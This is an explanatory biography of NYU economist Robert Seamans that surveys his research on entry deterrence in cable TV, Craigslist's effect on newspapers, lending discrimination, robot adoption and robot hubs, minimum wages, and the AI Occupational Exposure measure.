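# Robert Seamans: career and research on AI, robots and work

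## Education and early research on competition and credit

Robert Seamans is an American economist and a professor of management at New York University's Stern School of Business. According to his faculty page, he studies how firms use technology to compete and how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) affect the economy. He is not the NASA official of the same name (1918–2008).

His writing on machines and work uses a few terms from economics. Substitution means a technology does work a person used to do. Augmentation means it helps a person do more or better work. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use but that brings its full benefits only after they reorganize around it. A firm is a whole company, while an establishment is one of its sites, such as a single plant. The difference matters because a company may use robots in one plant but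 not in another.

### Training and appointments

Seamans earned a BA in English from Reed College in 1996, with a thesis on Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. That year he also taught English and took acting roles in Fuzhou, China. He then worked in Portland, Oregon, as a project manager at a trading company from 1997 to 1999 and on strategy at Corillian Corp in 2000. He received an MBA from Yale in 2001 and an MA in economics from Boston University in 2004, when he also worked at the consultancy Analysis Group. He finished a PhD in business administration at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business in 2009. Berkeley gave him its prize for the best dissertation in competition policy.

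Seamans joined NYU Stern in 2009 as an assistant professor, became an associate professor in 2015, received tenure in 2017 and became a full professor in 2023, with a courtesy post in economics. He spent 2015–2016 at the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and since 2020 he has directed Stern's Center for the Future of Management. Throughout, he has taught game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and his first research papers were about such choices.

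### Cable operators and city hall

As a doctoral student, Seamans studied how established cable television companies react when a rival might enter their market. In a 2008 working paper, *Pricing and Multi-Market Contact in the Cable TV Industry*, he noted that 99% of cities had only one established cable system, although the operator's contract with the city no longer kept competitors out. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 encouraged electric utilities to enter the business, and some cities own their electric utility. These cities already had service trucks, customer service staff and sometimes fiber-optic lines, and they could borrow through tax-free bonds. By 2002, close to 100 cities were selling cable television themselves.

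Seamans's main study of these markets, *Fighting City Hall*, appeared in *Management Science* in 2012 and covers more than 3,000 US cable systems. From the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, operators spent billions of dollars converting their networks from one-way to two-way, which let them sell internet and telephone service over the same cable. Seamans compared when operators upgraded in cities that owned an electric utility and in cities that did not. Operators facing a possible municipal rival upgraded sooner. In an earlier version, *Entry Deterrence and New Technology Deployment in Cable TV Markets*, he put the difference at 20% on average.

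Stronger demand for broadband in cities with their own utility seems an unlikely explanation for that gap, because operators there upgraded early but were then slower to sell the services that the upgrade made possible. In a second check, from the earlier version, the difference disappeared in states that had passed laws restricting a city's ability to build and run a cable system. Cities there still owned their utilities, but the threat that they would enter the cable business was weaker.

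Operators also reacted more strongly to a possible municipal entrant than to a possible private one. Seamans attributed this to the different objectives of public and private firms. In a summary for NYU, *New Study Reveals That Private Firms Feel More Threatened by Competition from Public Firms*, he connected the finding to the government's moves into banking, insurance and car making after the financial crisis. Nobody observed the operators' intentions, and Seamans claimed only that the evidence is "consistent with entry deterrence".

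In the 2008 working paper, Seamans examined the same question for prices, which a company can reverse more easily than an upgrade. He used a test from the economists Ellison and Ellison. Under certain conditions, a company that invests only to serve its customers should invest steadily more, or steadily less, as a market becomes more attractive. Deterrence breaks this pattern because it is most worthwhile where entry is possible but uncertain. A company gains little by trying to deter a rival that will enter anyway. Seamans found evidence that operators used price to deter telephone companies and city utilities, but none that they used it against other companies building cable networks.

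### Newspapers and Craigslist

After studying threatened entry, Seamans studied how newspapers responded to actual entry by Craigslist. He worked with Feng Zhu, then at the University of Southern California and later at Harvard Business School. The website, which runs mostly free classified ads, began in San Francisco in 1995 and spread city by city. Classified ads brought in about 40% of an average newspaper's revenue. Newspapers also sell to subscribers and to businesses that buy display ads beside the articles, and economists call a business that serves several such groups a multi-sided platform. Seamans and Zhu examined how a newspaper changes its other prices when it loses customers on one side.

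Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, worked out an answer with a small model. Let *m* and *n* stand for the numbers of potential classified and display advertisers, and let *p* be the subscription price, on a scale where nobody subscribes at a price of 1. The newspaper earns most when

*p* = (4 − *m* − *n*) / 8.

Advertisers pay to reach readers, so a newspaper with many advertisers keeps subscriptions cheap to attract more readers. When Craigslist takes classified advertisers away, *m* falls and the newspaper has less reason to discount subscriptions. If *m* and *n* both start at 1, the best price is 0.25 and three quarters of potential readers subscribe. If *m* drops to 0.5, the best price rises to about 0.31 and the share who subscribe falls to about 69%. Both ad rates also fall, because they are proportional to circulation in the model. More competition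 thus raises the subscription price, which would be surprising in an ordinary market.

To test this, the two researchers compared newspapers that employed a classified-ad editor, a sign that they depended on such ads, with newspapers that did not. They measured how much more the first group's prices changed after Craigslist reached the county, a method economists call difference-in-differences. The data came from trade yearbooks covering nearly every US newspaper, a directory of ad rates and archived Craigslist pages. Craigslist's slow rollout made the comparison possible. Sites such as eBay and Monster.com also took classified ads from newspapers, but they served the whole country from the start, so the researchers could separate out their effect by controlling for nationwide changes in each year.

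They published the finished study in 2014 as *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*. An NYU announcement from the previous year, *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers*, gives the estimates for newspapers that relied heavily on classified ads:

| Outcome after Craigslist's entry | Change |
|---|---|
| Classified-ad rates | −20.7% |
| Subscription prices | +3.3% |
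| Circulation | −4.4% |
| Display-ad rates | −3.1% |
| Differentiation from other newspapers | +16.5% |

These newspapers also became less likely to put their content online. Seamans and Zhu estimated that buyers of classified ads across the country saved $5 billion between 2000 and 2007.

All four price and circulation changes go in the direction the model predicts, but their sizes fit less well. In the 2010 model, both ad rates fall in the same proportion, but classified rates actually fell almost seven times as much as display rates. A likely reason is that newspapers had to cut classified rates to compete with a free alternative, whereas in the model Craigslist only shrinks the pool of advertisers. The draft also described the rise in subscription prices as less than 1%, but its regressions used logarithms, and the usual interpretation gives a rise of roughly 2 to 5%, in line with the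 later figure.

The main concern about the design is that Craigslist might have chosen places where newspapers were already changing. Seamans and Zhu found that counties with and without Craigslist had similar poverty, income, population and school dropout rates, and differed significantly only in age. They also argued that Craigslist did little to seek out profitable markets. By one outside estimate, it earned about $150 million from ads in 2009 but could have earned at least $1 billion. Neither point rules out the problem. They also could not tell how much of the lost circulation came from higher prices and how much from readers who no longer wanted a newspaper without the classifieds.

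The economists Djourelova, Durante and Martin later found, in *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, that newspapers cut staff after Craigslist arrived, especially editors covering politics, and then published less political news.

### Credit and race

Seamans has continued to use the approach of his cable and newspaper papers. He compares places that are similar except in one respect, often because a law or a company reached only some of them. He then looks for a further result that would differ if his explanation were wrong. Where official statistics are limited, he builds data from directories and archives, a habit that later led him to help design official survey questions about robots.

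A US Supreme Court ruling gave him another such comparison. In the *Marquette* case of December 1978, the court held that a bank could charge out-of-state credit card customers whatever interest its home state allowed. Over the next few years 14 states dropped their ceilings on card interest, apparently to attract and keep banks. Lenders could then offer cards at higher interest rates to people they considered risky. Aaron Chatterji, then at Duke University, and Seamans asked whether this helped people start businesses, particularly Black people, whom banks turned down more often.

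The preliminary draft *Credit Cards, Race, and Entrepreneurship* (Chatterji and Seamans, 2010) used data for 1971 to 1985 from the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. In an average year, 0.81% of full-time employees moved into self-employment. Removing the ceiling on credit card interest rates raised that share by 0.24 percentage points, and by a further 0.68 points for Black workers. The extra effect for Black workers was 1.29 points in states that had allowed slavery at the start of the Civil War and close to zero elsewhere. Black self-employment did not rise correspondingly when states loosened their rules on bank branches. The pattern fits the idea that credit cards offered a way around discrimination by banks.

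Chatterji and Seamans acknowledged a gap in the draft's argument, because they could not see whether the new business owners had paid for anything with a credit card. They also could not explain why some states dropped their ceilings and others kept them. When they looked only at the 14 states that dropped them, comparing states that acted earlier with those that acted later, the extra effect for Black workers remained, but the effect for everyone else was no longer statistically significant. The published article, *Entrepreneurial finance, credit cards, and race* (2012), keeps the main conclusion. Chatterji became chief economist of the US Department of Commerce in 2021 and of OpenAI in 2024.

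Seamans returned to the subject during the Covid-19 pandemic with Rachel Atkins, a postdoctoral researcher at NYU, and Lisa Cook, an economist at Michigan State University who joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in 2022. They studied the Paycheck Protection Program, through which lenders made nearly 5.2 million government-backed loans to small businesses between April and August 2020. The government carried all the risk of default and fixed the interest rate at 1%. Lenders therefore had no financial reason to treat race as a sign of risk and could not discriminate by charging more, but they could still discriminate by lending less.

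In *Discrimination in lending* (2021, published in a 2022 journal issue), Atkins, Cook and Seamans reported that Black-owned businesses received loans about 50% smaller than those of similar white-owned businesses. That figure treats a difference of 0.519 in the logarithm of the loan amount as a percentage, an approximation that works only for small differences. An exact conversion gives about 40%, which is still a large gap.

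By late July, after the government had admitted more lenders from outside traditional banking, the difference in loan size between Black and white borrowers was no longer statistically detectable. Five lenders tied to financial technology companies made about 5% of all loans up to April 30 and 32% afterwards. Among borrowers who stated their race, these lenders' loans to Black owners rose from 30 to 636, and their loans to white owners rose from 444 to 2,525. The number of nearby bank branches made almost no difference, though the authors had expected it to matter too. In a 2022 follow-up, *Using Technology to Tackle Discrimination in Lending*, the same three authors found that the five largest commercial banks made loans to Black borrowers about 59% smaller than those to similar white borrowers.

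With no court ruling or staggered rollout to use this time, Seamans and his co-authors compared businesses with the same number of jobs in the same industry and state, which gives weaker evidence. Only about 10% of the loans listed the owner's race, so they applied a statistical correction for who chose to report it. A harder problem is that loan size depended on payroll, and the study accounts for the number of jobs but not for wages. If Black-owned businesses paid less per worker, they would have qualified for smaller loans even from a perfectly fair lender. The data also left out rejected applications. A later paper by Scharfstein, of Harvard Business School, cites evidence that Black-owned firms were less likely than similar white-owned firms to get any money from the program.

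## The White House year and the robot research that followed

Seamans began working on robots in 2015, when he joined the staff of the White House Council of Economic Advisers (CEA). Economists then knew little about which American companies used robots, and after he left the White House he helped the Census Bureau find out. In later papers, he studies where factories install robots and whether higher minimum wages lead them to install more.

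### A senior economist at the White House

Congress created the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) in 1946 to give the president economic advice. The president appoints the chair and two members who lead it, and the Senate confirms the chair, who in Seamans's time was the economist Jason Furman. The chair and members sign the council's reports to the president, but staff economists do much of the analysis. The council's *Report to the President on the Activities of the Council* (2016) lists eight senior economists at the end of 2015. Seamans covered innovation, technology and industrial organization, the branch of economics that deals with competition between firms. On his CV, he gives his title as senior economist for technology, innovation and competition policy.

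Each senior economist is the council's lead specialist on an area. Laura Giuliano, who took the labor and education post that year, was to serve one term, prepare briefings for the president and the council's members, and contribute to the annual *Economic Report of the President*, according to the University of Miami (2015). The law requires little of the council beyond help with that report, so its influence depends on how useful the president and other senior officials find it, as the Council of Economic Advisers (2016) acknowledged in a history of its own work.

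In an interview with Aiden Singh (2025), *Robert Seamans On The Economic Effects Of AI*, Seamans said he worked on issues including robots, AI, broadband, patents, autonomous vehicles and drones. He spent most of his time on the trade-offs of each policy, since in his view every policy has some. The council explained these trade-offs to the politicians, who also considered other factors and made the decision.

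In the spring of 2016 the CEA published briefs on broadband access, patent lawsuits and competition. All three subjects were in Seamans's area, but the council issued the briefs under its own name. By the end of the year Victor Bennett, who had written a paper on the concert industry with Seamans and Feng Zhu, held the innovation post. The Executive Office of the President issued its report on AI and jobs that December, after Seamans had left. He kept in touch with some of his White House colleagues, and in 2017 he published an article on AI and competition policy with Samuel Himel, a former CEA research economist.

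### Robots in the 2016 Economic Report

The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) released its annual report in February 2016. According to Robohub's *White House economic report looks to robotics for the future* (2016), it was the first to feature robotics. The fifth chapter, *Technology and Innovation* (2016), is mainly about productivity growth but spends several pages on robotics. It also cites Seamans's 2012 cable study in arguing that startups push established companies to innovate.

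The CEA relied on a study by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels for the effect of robots on economic growth. Using data from 17 countries for 1993 to 2007, they estimated that robots added an average of 0.37 percentage points a year to economic growth, about a tenth of the total. They also estimated that robots added 0.36 points to the yearly growth of output per hour worked, an effect the CEA compared to that of the steam engine.

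The council then looked at how quickly robots were spreading. Worldwide shipments of industrial robots rose from about 121,000 in 2010 to 229,000 in 2014, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. The council thought it was too early to tell whether this meant faster growth ahead. Seamans told Singh that shipments reached roughly 550,000 in 2024, with about half going to China. The United States had fewer robots per worker than Japan and Germany, especially outside the car industry, where it had 76 per 10,000 workers in 2012, compared with 147 in Germany and 219 in Japan. The CEA also counted robotics patents and found close to 350 in each of 2013 and 2014, up from about 150 a year in the 2000s.

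The evidence on workers was more limited. Graetz and Michaels had found higher wages in industries with more robots, which might mean robots make workers more valuable. But the CEA pointed out that if an employer replaces its lowest-paid workers with robots, the average wage of the remaining workers goes up even if nobody got a raise. Graetz and Michaels also found some evidence that low-skilled workers worked fewer hours in industries with more robots.

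The CEA also compared occupations by hourly wage, using estimates by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of how likely each occupation was to be automated. The median probability was 0.83 for occupations paying less than $20 an hour, 0.31 for those paying $20 to $40, and 0.04 for those paying more. These numbers are forecasts of what machines might do and don't measure how many jobs robots had already taken. Seamans later called the measure "subjective" and "forward-looking".

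The council wrote that most economists thought mass unemployment unlikely, because workers displaced by earlier machines had moved into new jobs. It put more weight on the speed of change. If half of all jobs became obsolete in a single year, the economy might take decades to recover, but the same change spread over many decades would do much less damage. The council recommended training for displaced workers. It said the question of whether robots mostly replace workers or help them could not be fully answered, "largely because of limited research on the economic impact of robots".

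### A survey question about robots

Some of that research required better data. In his slides *Robotics, Automation and the Economy* (May 2016), Seamans listed the data available to economists. The IFR counted robot shipments by country, industry and year, so its figures could not show which plants or towns had robots. The other sources were patents, general Census data on computers, and forecasts such as Frey and Osborne's. Seamans wanted to know when robots replace workers, when they complement them, and how the effects differ from place to place.

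He proposed a systematic US survey and drafted two sample questions. One was "Last year, how much money did your establishment spend on robotics?" The other was whether the establishment had considered using robots instead of human labor.

In January 2017 Seamans published a column in *Forbes* titled *We Won't Even Know If A Robot Takes Your Job*, and in March he published another that opposed a tax on robots. That year he also won three grants for research on robots, receiving $100,738 from the National Science Foundation, $95,000 from the Kauffman Foundation and $53,600 from the Hewlett Foundation. He worked on survey questions the same year with Catherine Buffington of the Census Bureau and the economist Javier Miranda, who was later at the Halle Institute for Economic Research in Germany. They put the drafts through cognitive testing, which checks how respondents understand a question.

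The Census Bureau added three questions to its Annual Survey of Manufactures, which goes to about 50,000 establishments, for the years 2018 to 2020. The bureau asked plants how many robots they were using, how many they had bought and how much they had spent on robotic equipment. The survey thus includes a question similar to the first of Seamans's sample questions but none similar to the second, and the answers cannot show directly whether a robot took over work from a person.

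The bureau also asks about robots in its Annual Business Survey, which covers whole firms in all industries. Seamans and his co-authors compared the two surveys for single-site manufacturers and found that a significant share of the answers seemed inconsistent. The surveys define robots differently and cover different periods, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### Robot hubs

Seamans, Buffington and Miranda analyzed the first year of answers with Nathan Goldschlag of the Census Bureau, J. Frank Li (then at Stanford) and Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist known for his work on information technology and productivity. Their fullest account is Brynjolfsson, Buffington and colleagues (2023), *The Characteristics and Geographic Distribution of Robot Hubs in U.S. Manufacturing Establishments*. The six also published short articles on robot hubs in *AEA Papers & Proceedings* in 2023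 and 2025.

Robots were still uncommon. The Census Bureau estimated that 9.8% of the plants surveyed had robots in 2018 and 11.1% in 2019. These plants tended to be large, so their share of manufacturing employment was higher, at 22.5% in 2018 and 25.7% in 2019. In 2018, plants with robots employed 39.3% of workers in transportation equipment, which includes cars and car parts, but only 3.8% in leather goods.

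The six authors used answers from about 35,000 plants. Robot use rose steeply with plant size and had little to do with plant age. The size of the parent company also mattered little once they accounted for plant size. Plants with robots spent more on other equipment, had a larger share of production workers and paid less per worker. In their conclusion, the authors write that these plants paid more, which contradicts their own regressions. They took the larger share of production workers as a sign that robots mostly complement those workers. But the data cover a single year, and the plants with robots may have had even more production workers before the robots came.

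The main finding is that robots are geographically concentrated. The authors divided the country into areas made up of a city or town and the surrounding counties. The 10% of areas with the most robots had over 77% of all robots, and in half of the areas almost no plant reported having one. This is partly expected, because car plants use many robots and cluster in certain places, so the authors also compared places within each industry. In transportation equipment, robot use averaged below 1% in the quarter of states with the lowest rates and 39% in the quarter with the highest.

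They defined robot hubs as areas where robots were much more common than the local mix of industries would predict. For each industry in an area, they subtracted the national share of plants with robots from the local share. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to industries with more plants. An area counted as a hub if its average was in the top quarter and it had at least 20 plants in the data.

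Some areas would pass this test by luck. If every plant in the country had the same 10% chance of having a robot, about one in eight areas with 20 plants would have none, and about as many would have four or more. The authors checked for this in the state data by giving more weight to industries with more workers. Differences of more than five percentage points from the national rate remained common in both directions, so luck in small samples does not fully explain them. The hub measure also leaves out plant size, but location still helped to predict which plants had robots in a separate analysis that accounted for size.

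When Singh asked him to explain the result, Seamans described two imaginary cities, "Cleveland A" and "Cleveland B", with the same industries and pattern of employment. One has many robots and the other hardly any. He thinks the most interesting difference between such places is the presence of robot integrators, engineering firms that design and install robot systems for manufacturers. Seamans has visited some in rural Michigan and Ohio. An integrator builds a copy of the customer's production line in a warehouse-like space and works out what the robot should do, how to rearrange the line and what other equipment it needs. Once the line runs well, the integrator takes it apart and reassembles it at the customer's plant.

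An area with at least one integrator was 20 to 25 percentage points more likely to be a hub than a similar area without one. Integrators make robots easier to adopt, but they also have good reason to open where manufacturers already want robots, and Seamans acknowledges that his data cannot fully separate the two explanations. If the first explains much of the pattern, a shortage of practical knowledge is part of the reason so few plants have robots, and cheaper robots alone would not fix that shortage.

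Hubs also had higher union membership. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that employers may have more reason to replace unionized workers, or that unions may help train workers for the new machines. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. In the 2025 interview, Seamans called union membership "less important" than the uneven adoption and the integrators.

### Why robot hubs are a problem for earlier studies

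Before the survey, economists who wanted to know what robots did to local jobs had to estimate where the robots were. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo made one method popular in a 2020 study of the United States. For each area, they started from

*predicted robots per worker* = sum over industries of (*industry's share of local workers* × *robots per worker in that industry nationally*).

Suppose that 20% of workers in each Cleveland make cars, that the car industry has 100 robots per 1,000 workers, and that no other local industry uses robots. The formula gives each city 20 robots per 1,000 workers, but Cleveland A might actually have 38 and Cleveland B only 2. A researcher comparing jobs in the two cities would treat them as equally exposed to robots.

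If errors like this are unrelated to the local industry mix and to anything else that affects jobs, they largely cancel out over hundreds of areas and only make the estimate less precise. Errors that follow a pattern can bias it. If integrators gather where car plants are common, for example, these places have even more robots than the formula predicts. Researchers would then attribute the effect of all those robots to the smaller predicted number and overstate each robot's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested adjusting the formula for the presence of integrators.

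They also checked whether robot hubs matched the places where Acemoglu and Restrepo had found losses. Being a hub was not significantly related to changes in the share of people employed. Wages had tended to do worse in hubs, but that link weakened once the analysis accounted for integrators and unions. This is only a loose test of the earlier study, because that study covered changes between 1990 and 2007 and the robot counts are from 2018.

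Seamans told Singh that the hub findings were "disproving" the assumption of even adoption. That is fair for US manufacturing, but researchers elsewhere often have nothing better than the formula. Seamans himself used it in *Pain or Anxiety?* (Liu, Luo and Seamans, 2023), a study of robots and workers' health in China. Researchers still use it for the United States too, as in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026). That study faces another limit of the IFR data, which combine the United States with Canada and Mexico before 2010.

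### Minimum wages and robots

The Census survey covers too few years to show how plants respond when a law changes. Seamans, Brynjolfsson, Li and Miranda, joined by Andrew Wang of Stanford, therefore used customs records to study whether manufacturers are more likely to adopt robots when the minimum wage goes up. Their working paper is titled *Minimum Wages and Rise of the Robots* (Brynjolfsson, Li and colleagues, 2026).

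The five authors linked records of robot imports to confidential Census data for 1992 to 2021. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Top AI economist who found 'significant and disproportionate impact' on entry-level jobs* that they followed about 240,000 single-site manufacturing firms. They counted a firm as an adopter from the time it began to import robots from suppliers in countries such as Japan, Germany and Switzerland. Because each firm had only one site, they knew which state's minimum wage applied to the plant that imported the robot.

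States with high minimum wages differ from other states in many ways, so a simple comparison could mislead. The authors prefer to compare firms in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border. These firms share much the same local economy but face different minimum wages. According to Lichtenberg, the authors also accounted for each firm's size, age and industry, and for state right-to-work laws, which limit unions' power to collect fees from workers. *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, an earlier paper, used the same border comparison to study spending on computers.

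They found that a 10% increase in the minimum wage raises robot adoption by about 8%. The border comparison gave 8.4%. Both figures are percentages of the average adoption rate, which is low, and not percentage points. If, hypothetically, 100 out of every 10,000 firms adopt robots in a given period, an 8% increase would bring the number to 108 and the adoption rate from 1% to 1.08%.

Import records don't show which plants bought imported robots through an American distributor or integrator, so the true adoption rate is probably higher than the measured one. This matters less for the 8% figure, as long as firms on both sides of the border are equally likely to buy that way. Leaving out companies with several plants may matter more, because they include many of the largest manufacturers, and the heaviest robot users tend to be large. The comparison may also understate the effect, because workers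 can commute across the border and a higher minimum wage on one side may push up pay on the other.

Lichtenberg cites similar research from China and Germany, which found that higher minimum wages led some manufacturers to adopt robots. In Turkey, a 33.5% minimum-wage increase in 2016 had no significant effect on manufacturers overall, but medium-sized and large firms became more likely to import robots.

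The study did not measure what happens to workers whom robots displace, including whether they find other jobs or what those jobs pay, so it cannot settle whether a higher minimum wage leaves factory workers better or worse off. In NYU Stern's *Minimum Wage Hikes Accelerate the Robot Revolution*, Seamans said the research "does not imply that minimum wages are inherently harmful" and called for retraining and other help for workers as firms modernize.

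The workers who lose out may be at firms that don't buy robots. Seamans told Singh that about half a dozen studies have found that firms with robots perform better and add more jobs than firms without them, apparently at those firms' expense. A plant that installs a robot could hire more people while a competitor in another state lays people off. A survey of the first plant would miss those layoffs, and so would a comparison across its nearest state border.

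## Measuring which occupations AI affects, with Edward Felten and Manav Raj

In the late 2010s, economists had little systematic data on AI. It is harder to count in a survey than the robots in a plant because it is software that a company may use in many jobs at once. Seamans, Edward Felten and Manav Raj therefore scored each occupation by how closely the abilities it requires are related to what AI can do. They called the score AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE). A high score means that AI is relevant to a job, not that it will replace the worker.

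### Felten and Raj

Felten was a professor of computer science and public affairs at Princeton and the founding director of its Center for Information Technology Policy. The White House (2015) announced his appointment as Deputy US Chief Technology Officer in May 2015, and he served from June 2015 to January 2017, according to Princeton University (2017). His term overlapped with Seamans's year at the Council of Economic Advisers, but Felten worked in the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and they may not have met there. Seamans was an affiliate of Felten's Princeton center in 2018–2019. Felten later co-founded Offchain Labs, a blockchain company, and became its chief scientist.

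Raj was a doctoral student in management at NYU Stern, and Seamans served on his dissertation committee. Raj finished his doctorate in 2022 and took a job at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School.

### The first version

Frey and Osborne had estimated how likely machines were to take over each occupation. In a December 2017 draft, *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, Felten, Raj and Seamans left open whether AI would replace workers or help them. They divided AI into categories, such as image recognition and translation, because each advances at its own pace and may matter to different jobs. They treated each occupation as a set of abilities.

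To measure progress in each category, they used test results collected by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit. They then made a table linking the categories to the 52 abilities in O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations, relying on their own best estimates and help from some computer science PhD students. They called the result "rudimentary".

Felten, Raj and Seamans reasoned that the government, in its 2018 update, would be more likely to rewrite the official definitions of occupations that AI had already changed. The correlation between their scores and the planned changes was 0.07, which was statistically significant but meant that the scores accounted for only about half of 1% of the variation in which definitions changed. The published version, *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018), estimates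 which occupations AI had changed most between 2010 and 2015.

The draft also simulated future advances in image recognition, speech recognition and video-game playing. Transportation jobs were among the most affected in all three simulations. In the dataset the authors released in 2021, however, truck transportation is one of the 20 least exposed industries. By then they had replaced the table and changed the formula, so the rankings can depend heavily on such choices. They had also replaced "impact" with the more cautious "exposure" in the measure's name, which was AI Occupational Impact in a 2019 working paper, *The Occupational Impact of Artificial Intelligence*.

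### How the score works

The standard version comes from Felten, Raj and Seamans's 2021 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*. It is forward-looking and no longer uses the EFF's data on the speed of progress. It keeps ten applications in which the EFF had recorded advances since 2010. The four language applications are language modeling, translation, speech recognition and reading comprehension. The three image applications are image generation, image recognition and visual question answering, which means working out what is happening in a picture. Two more are strategy games, such as chess, and real-time video games. The tenth is recognizing instrumental music.

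They replaced the hand-built table with a survey on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a comparison of seven exposure measures, reports that the survey had 2,000 US respondents, 200 for each application. Respondents considered whether the application could be used for each of the 52 abilities, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. Their answers gave each of the 520 pairs of applications and abilities a relatedness score between 0 and 1.

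Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the relatedness of application *i* to ability *j*. The exposure of an ability is the sum of its ten scores:

*A*ⱼ = *x*₁ⱼ + *x*₂ⱼ + … + *x*₁₀ⱼ

An ability that scored 0.5 with every application would have an exposure of 5. O*NET rates how prevalent each ability is in an occupation (*L*) and how important it is (*I*). The authors put both ratings on the same scale and multiplied them to get a weight. The score for occupation *k* is the weighted average of the ability exposures:

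AIOEₖ = [sum over abilities of *A*ⱼ × *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ] ÷ [sum over abilities of *L*ⱼₖ × *I*ⱼₖ]

(The authors print *A*ᵢⱼ for *A*ⱼ in both the 2021 and the 2023 papers, although the first step has already added up the applications.)

Suppose there were only two abilities, reasoning with an exposure of 6 and strength with an exposure of 2. If an office job had weights of 0.8 for reasoning and 0.2 for strength, its score would be 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.2. A warehouse job with weights of 0.3 for reasoning and 0.7 for strength would score 3.2.

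Finally, the authors rescaled the scores of all 774 occupations so that the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, is 1. The rescaled scores run from −2.67 to 1.53, and a negative score means below-average exposure. Because the average is always zero, the scores can be used to compare occupations with one another, but not to tell whether AI has become more capable overall.

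Dividing by the total weight moved surgeons from third place to 387th, in the middle of the list, and physicists from fourth to 61st. Surgeons use a wide range of abilities, including many physical ones, while physicists rely mostly on a few cognitive ones. The authors wanted to avoid giving occupations high scores just because they require many abilities. But AI may be as useful for a surgeon's diagnosis as for a physicist's calculation, and the surgeon's score is lower partly because the job also requires steady hands.

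Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries ranked highest, and dancers, fitness trainers and painters' helpers ranked lowest. Cognitive abilities explain most of the ranking. Surgeons and slaughterhouse workers both need dexterity, but surgeons are at the 52nd percentile and slaughterhouse workers at the 2nd, because surgery also requires much more reasoning. Sensory abilities, such as vision and hearing, also matter. Cognitive abilities account for 80% of the weight for both accountants and mathematical technicians, but accountants are at the 99th percentile and the technicians at the 68th. Most of the accountants' other abilities are sensory, while nearly half of the technicians' are physical.

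Felten, Raj and Seamans also averaged the scores by industry, weighted by its employment in each occupation, and then by county, weighted by its mix of industries. Exposure was high from Boston to Washington and in the San Francisco Bay Area. The county scores assume that an industry employs the same mix of occupations everywhere, which is like an assumption that Seamans's robot research called into question. Two counties with the same mix of industries therefore get the same score, even if one has an insurer's head office and the other its claims-processing center.

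### Checking the scores

The scores were hard to check because there was no independent record of exposure to compare them with. One concern was that the Mechanical Turk respondents might know little about AI. But the table stayed much the same when Felten and colleagues kept only respondents with graduate degrees, or only those with degrees in computer science or engineering. The scores also changed little when the researchers used different sets of applications.

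They also found a strong positive correlation between an occupation's AIOE and how often its job postings asked for AI skills. This is better evidence than the definition changes in the first draft, but employers may ask for AI skills because they want people to build AI systems, rather than because AI is useful for the occupation's ordinary work.

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a study of job postings by Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors, used an earlier version of the scores and two other measures to identify work that AI could do. *AI and Jobs*, a 2025 report by Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, one of Seamans's co-authors on robot hubs, used AIOE to rank occupations and checked the results with other exposure measures.

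### The language-model version

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023 Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, had adapted the score to language models. They gave each application a weight, αᵢ, in the first step:

*A*ⱼ = α₁*x*₁ⱼ + α₂*x*₂ⱼ + … + α₁₀*x*₁₀ⱼ

In the original version every weight is 1. For the new version, Felten, Raj and Seamans set the weight for language modeling to 1 and the other nine to 0. They kept the survey answers and the rest of the calculation the same. In a second paper that spring, *Occupational Heterogeneity in Exposure to Generative AI* (2023), they also studied exposure to image generation. The table shows the top five occupations for each version. The image-generation ranking comes from a 2024 talk by Seamans, *Occupational Exposure to AI*. All the teachers in the table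 work in higher education.

| Rank | All ten applications | Language modeling | Image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Genetic counselors | Telemarketers | Interior designers |
| 2 | Financial examiners | English language and literature teachers | Architects |
| 3 | Actuaries | Foreign language and literature teachers | Chemical engineers |
| 4 | Purchasing agents | History teachers | Art directors |
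| 5 | Budget analysts | Law teachers | Astronomers |

Teachers in higher education hold 14 of the top 20 places for language modeling, compared with one in the original list. Legal services rose from fourth to first among industries, ahead of securities and investments. Seamans told Singh that the image-generation list includes occupations that produce images, such as graphic design, and occupations that involve picturing things in three dimensions, such as chemical engineering and air traffic control.

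Better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed to language modeling. The authors matched 708 occupations to 2021 wage data, sorted them by exposure into 20 equal groups and plotted each group's average wage. Averaging hides differences within each group, so the link is looser for individual occupations than the plots suggest. Telemarketers, for example, are the most exposed occupation but are not well paid.

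The new scores had a correlation of 0.979 with the original ones, so the original scores account for about 96% of the variation in the new ones. A researcher comparing hundreds of occupations would get nearly the same results from either set. If both sets are standardized, an occupation's two scores typically differ by about 0.2 standard deviations.

The top-20 lists nevertheless have only four occupations in common, because scores at the top are close together. In the 2021 data the highest score was 1.53 and physicists, in 61st place, had 1.35, so a change of 0.2 can move an occupation dozens of places. The update is most useful for comparing occupations that were already highly exposed. University teachers rank higher among these occupations when the score counts only language, but this does not show that their exposure jumped.

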